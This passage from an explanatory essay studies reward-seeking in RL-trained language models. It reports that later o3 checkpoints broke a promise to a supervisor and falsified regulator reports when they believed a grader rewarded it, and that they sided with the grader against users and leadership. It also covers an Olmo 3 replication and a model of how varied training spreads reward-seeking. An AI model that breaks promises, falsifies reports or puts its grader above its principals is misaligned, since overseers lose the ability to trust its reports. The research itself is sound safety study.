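They then tested four versions of o3 from different stages of the run without safety training. The tests put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law over three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and nobody knows why.

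The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
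|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern. The late version's rate of 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any documents. So the documents mostly worked by making the model more honest when it believed honesty was to its advantage.

In one way, these results bring real training closer to the ideal, because an agent that correctly guesses what its grader rewards, and always does it, follows an optimal policy for the written reward. But the reward function that trained o3 didn't determine what the model would do in this situation, because the model's behaviour also depended on its beliefs about the reward. The two late copies in each comparison had the same history of real rewards and differed only in what they had since read about an imaginary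 grader.

The trend could have other explanations. Later versions might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so remember them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and think neither accounts for the trend. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. All four versions come from a single run, before any safety training, so they aren't the o3 that the public used.

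*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training differed from o3's, so this result doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that any training with verifiable rewards produces reward-seekers.

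### When varied training favours reward-seeking

What might explain the difference between such cases? *Physics of RL*, an essay from the same line of research, offers a simple model. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward in a given attempt. Let s_R be the average reward of the attempts in which it does, and s_L the average reward of the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is

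p · s_R + (1 − p) · s_L

Training adjusts the system to increase this sum. If p, s_R and s_L each follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve in their own adjustable parameter, the push towards more reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L), and the push towards better task-specific skill is proportional to (1 − p) · s_L(1 − s_L).

Suppose reward-seeking starts out rare but useful, with p = 0.001, s_R = 0.6 and s_L = 0.4. The push towards reward-seeking is then about 0.0002, while the push towards task-specific skill is about 0.24, roughly 1,200 times as strong. The model gets good at the task through task-specific skill, so the advantage of reward-seeking disappears before p has changed much.

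Training on many different tasks can change the outcome. Suppose that learning to reason about reward on one task carries over fully to all the others, while task-specific skills don't carry over at all. With 1,000 tasks, the pushes towards reward-seeking add up to about 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.24 behind each separate skill. This gives reward-seeking a chance to spread before its advantage is gone. If the starting probability p is ten times lower, the same push takes roughly ten times as many tasks. In the essay's simulations, the number of tasks needed rises as the starting probability falls, following a nearly straight line on a log-log plot.

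The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over at least as well as the alternatives. One commenter on *Physics of RL* thought it quite plausible that narrower motives make good strategies easier to find. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously, since it sorts every attempt into one of two categories and treats reward-seeking as a single number.

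In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develop a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This might be because a fixed amount of training leaves less practice for each task when there are more tasks. A million attempts split evenly over ten tasks gives each task 100,000, which is plenty of practice for a specialised habit. With 10,000 tasks, each gets only 100, but a strategy that works on every task, such as reward-seeking, still gets practice from all million.

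Doing what the user asked is also a strategy that works on every task, so variety alone doesn't determine whether training produces an obedient model or a reward-seeking one. If the graders are right on every task, both models get the same reward. If the graders are wrong on 1% of tasks, and the model can tell which, the reward-seeking model can get up to 1% more, and variety may help that small advantage spread. More varied levels fixed the agent that ran past the coin because the reward was correct on all of them, but with faulty graders, more variety could make the problem worse.
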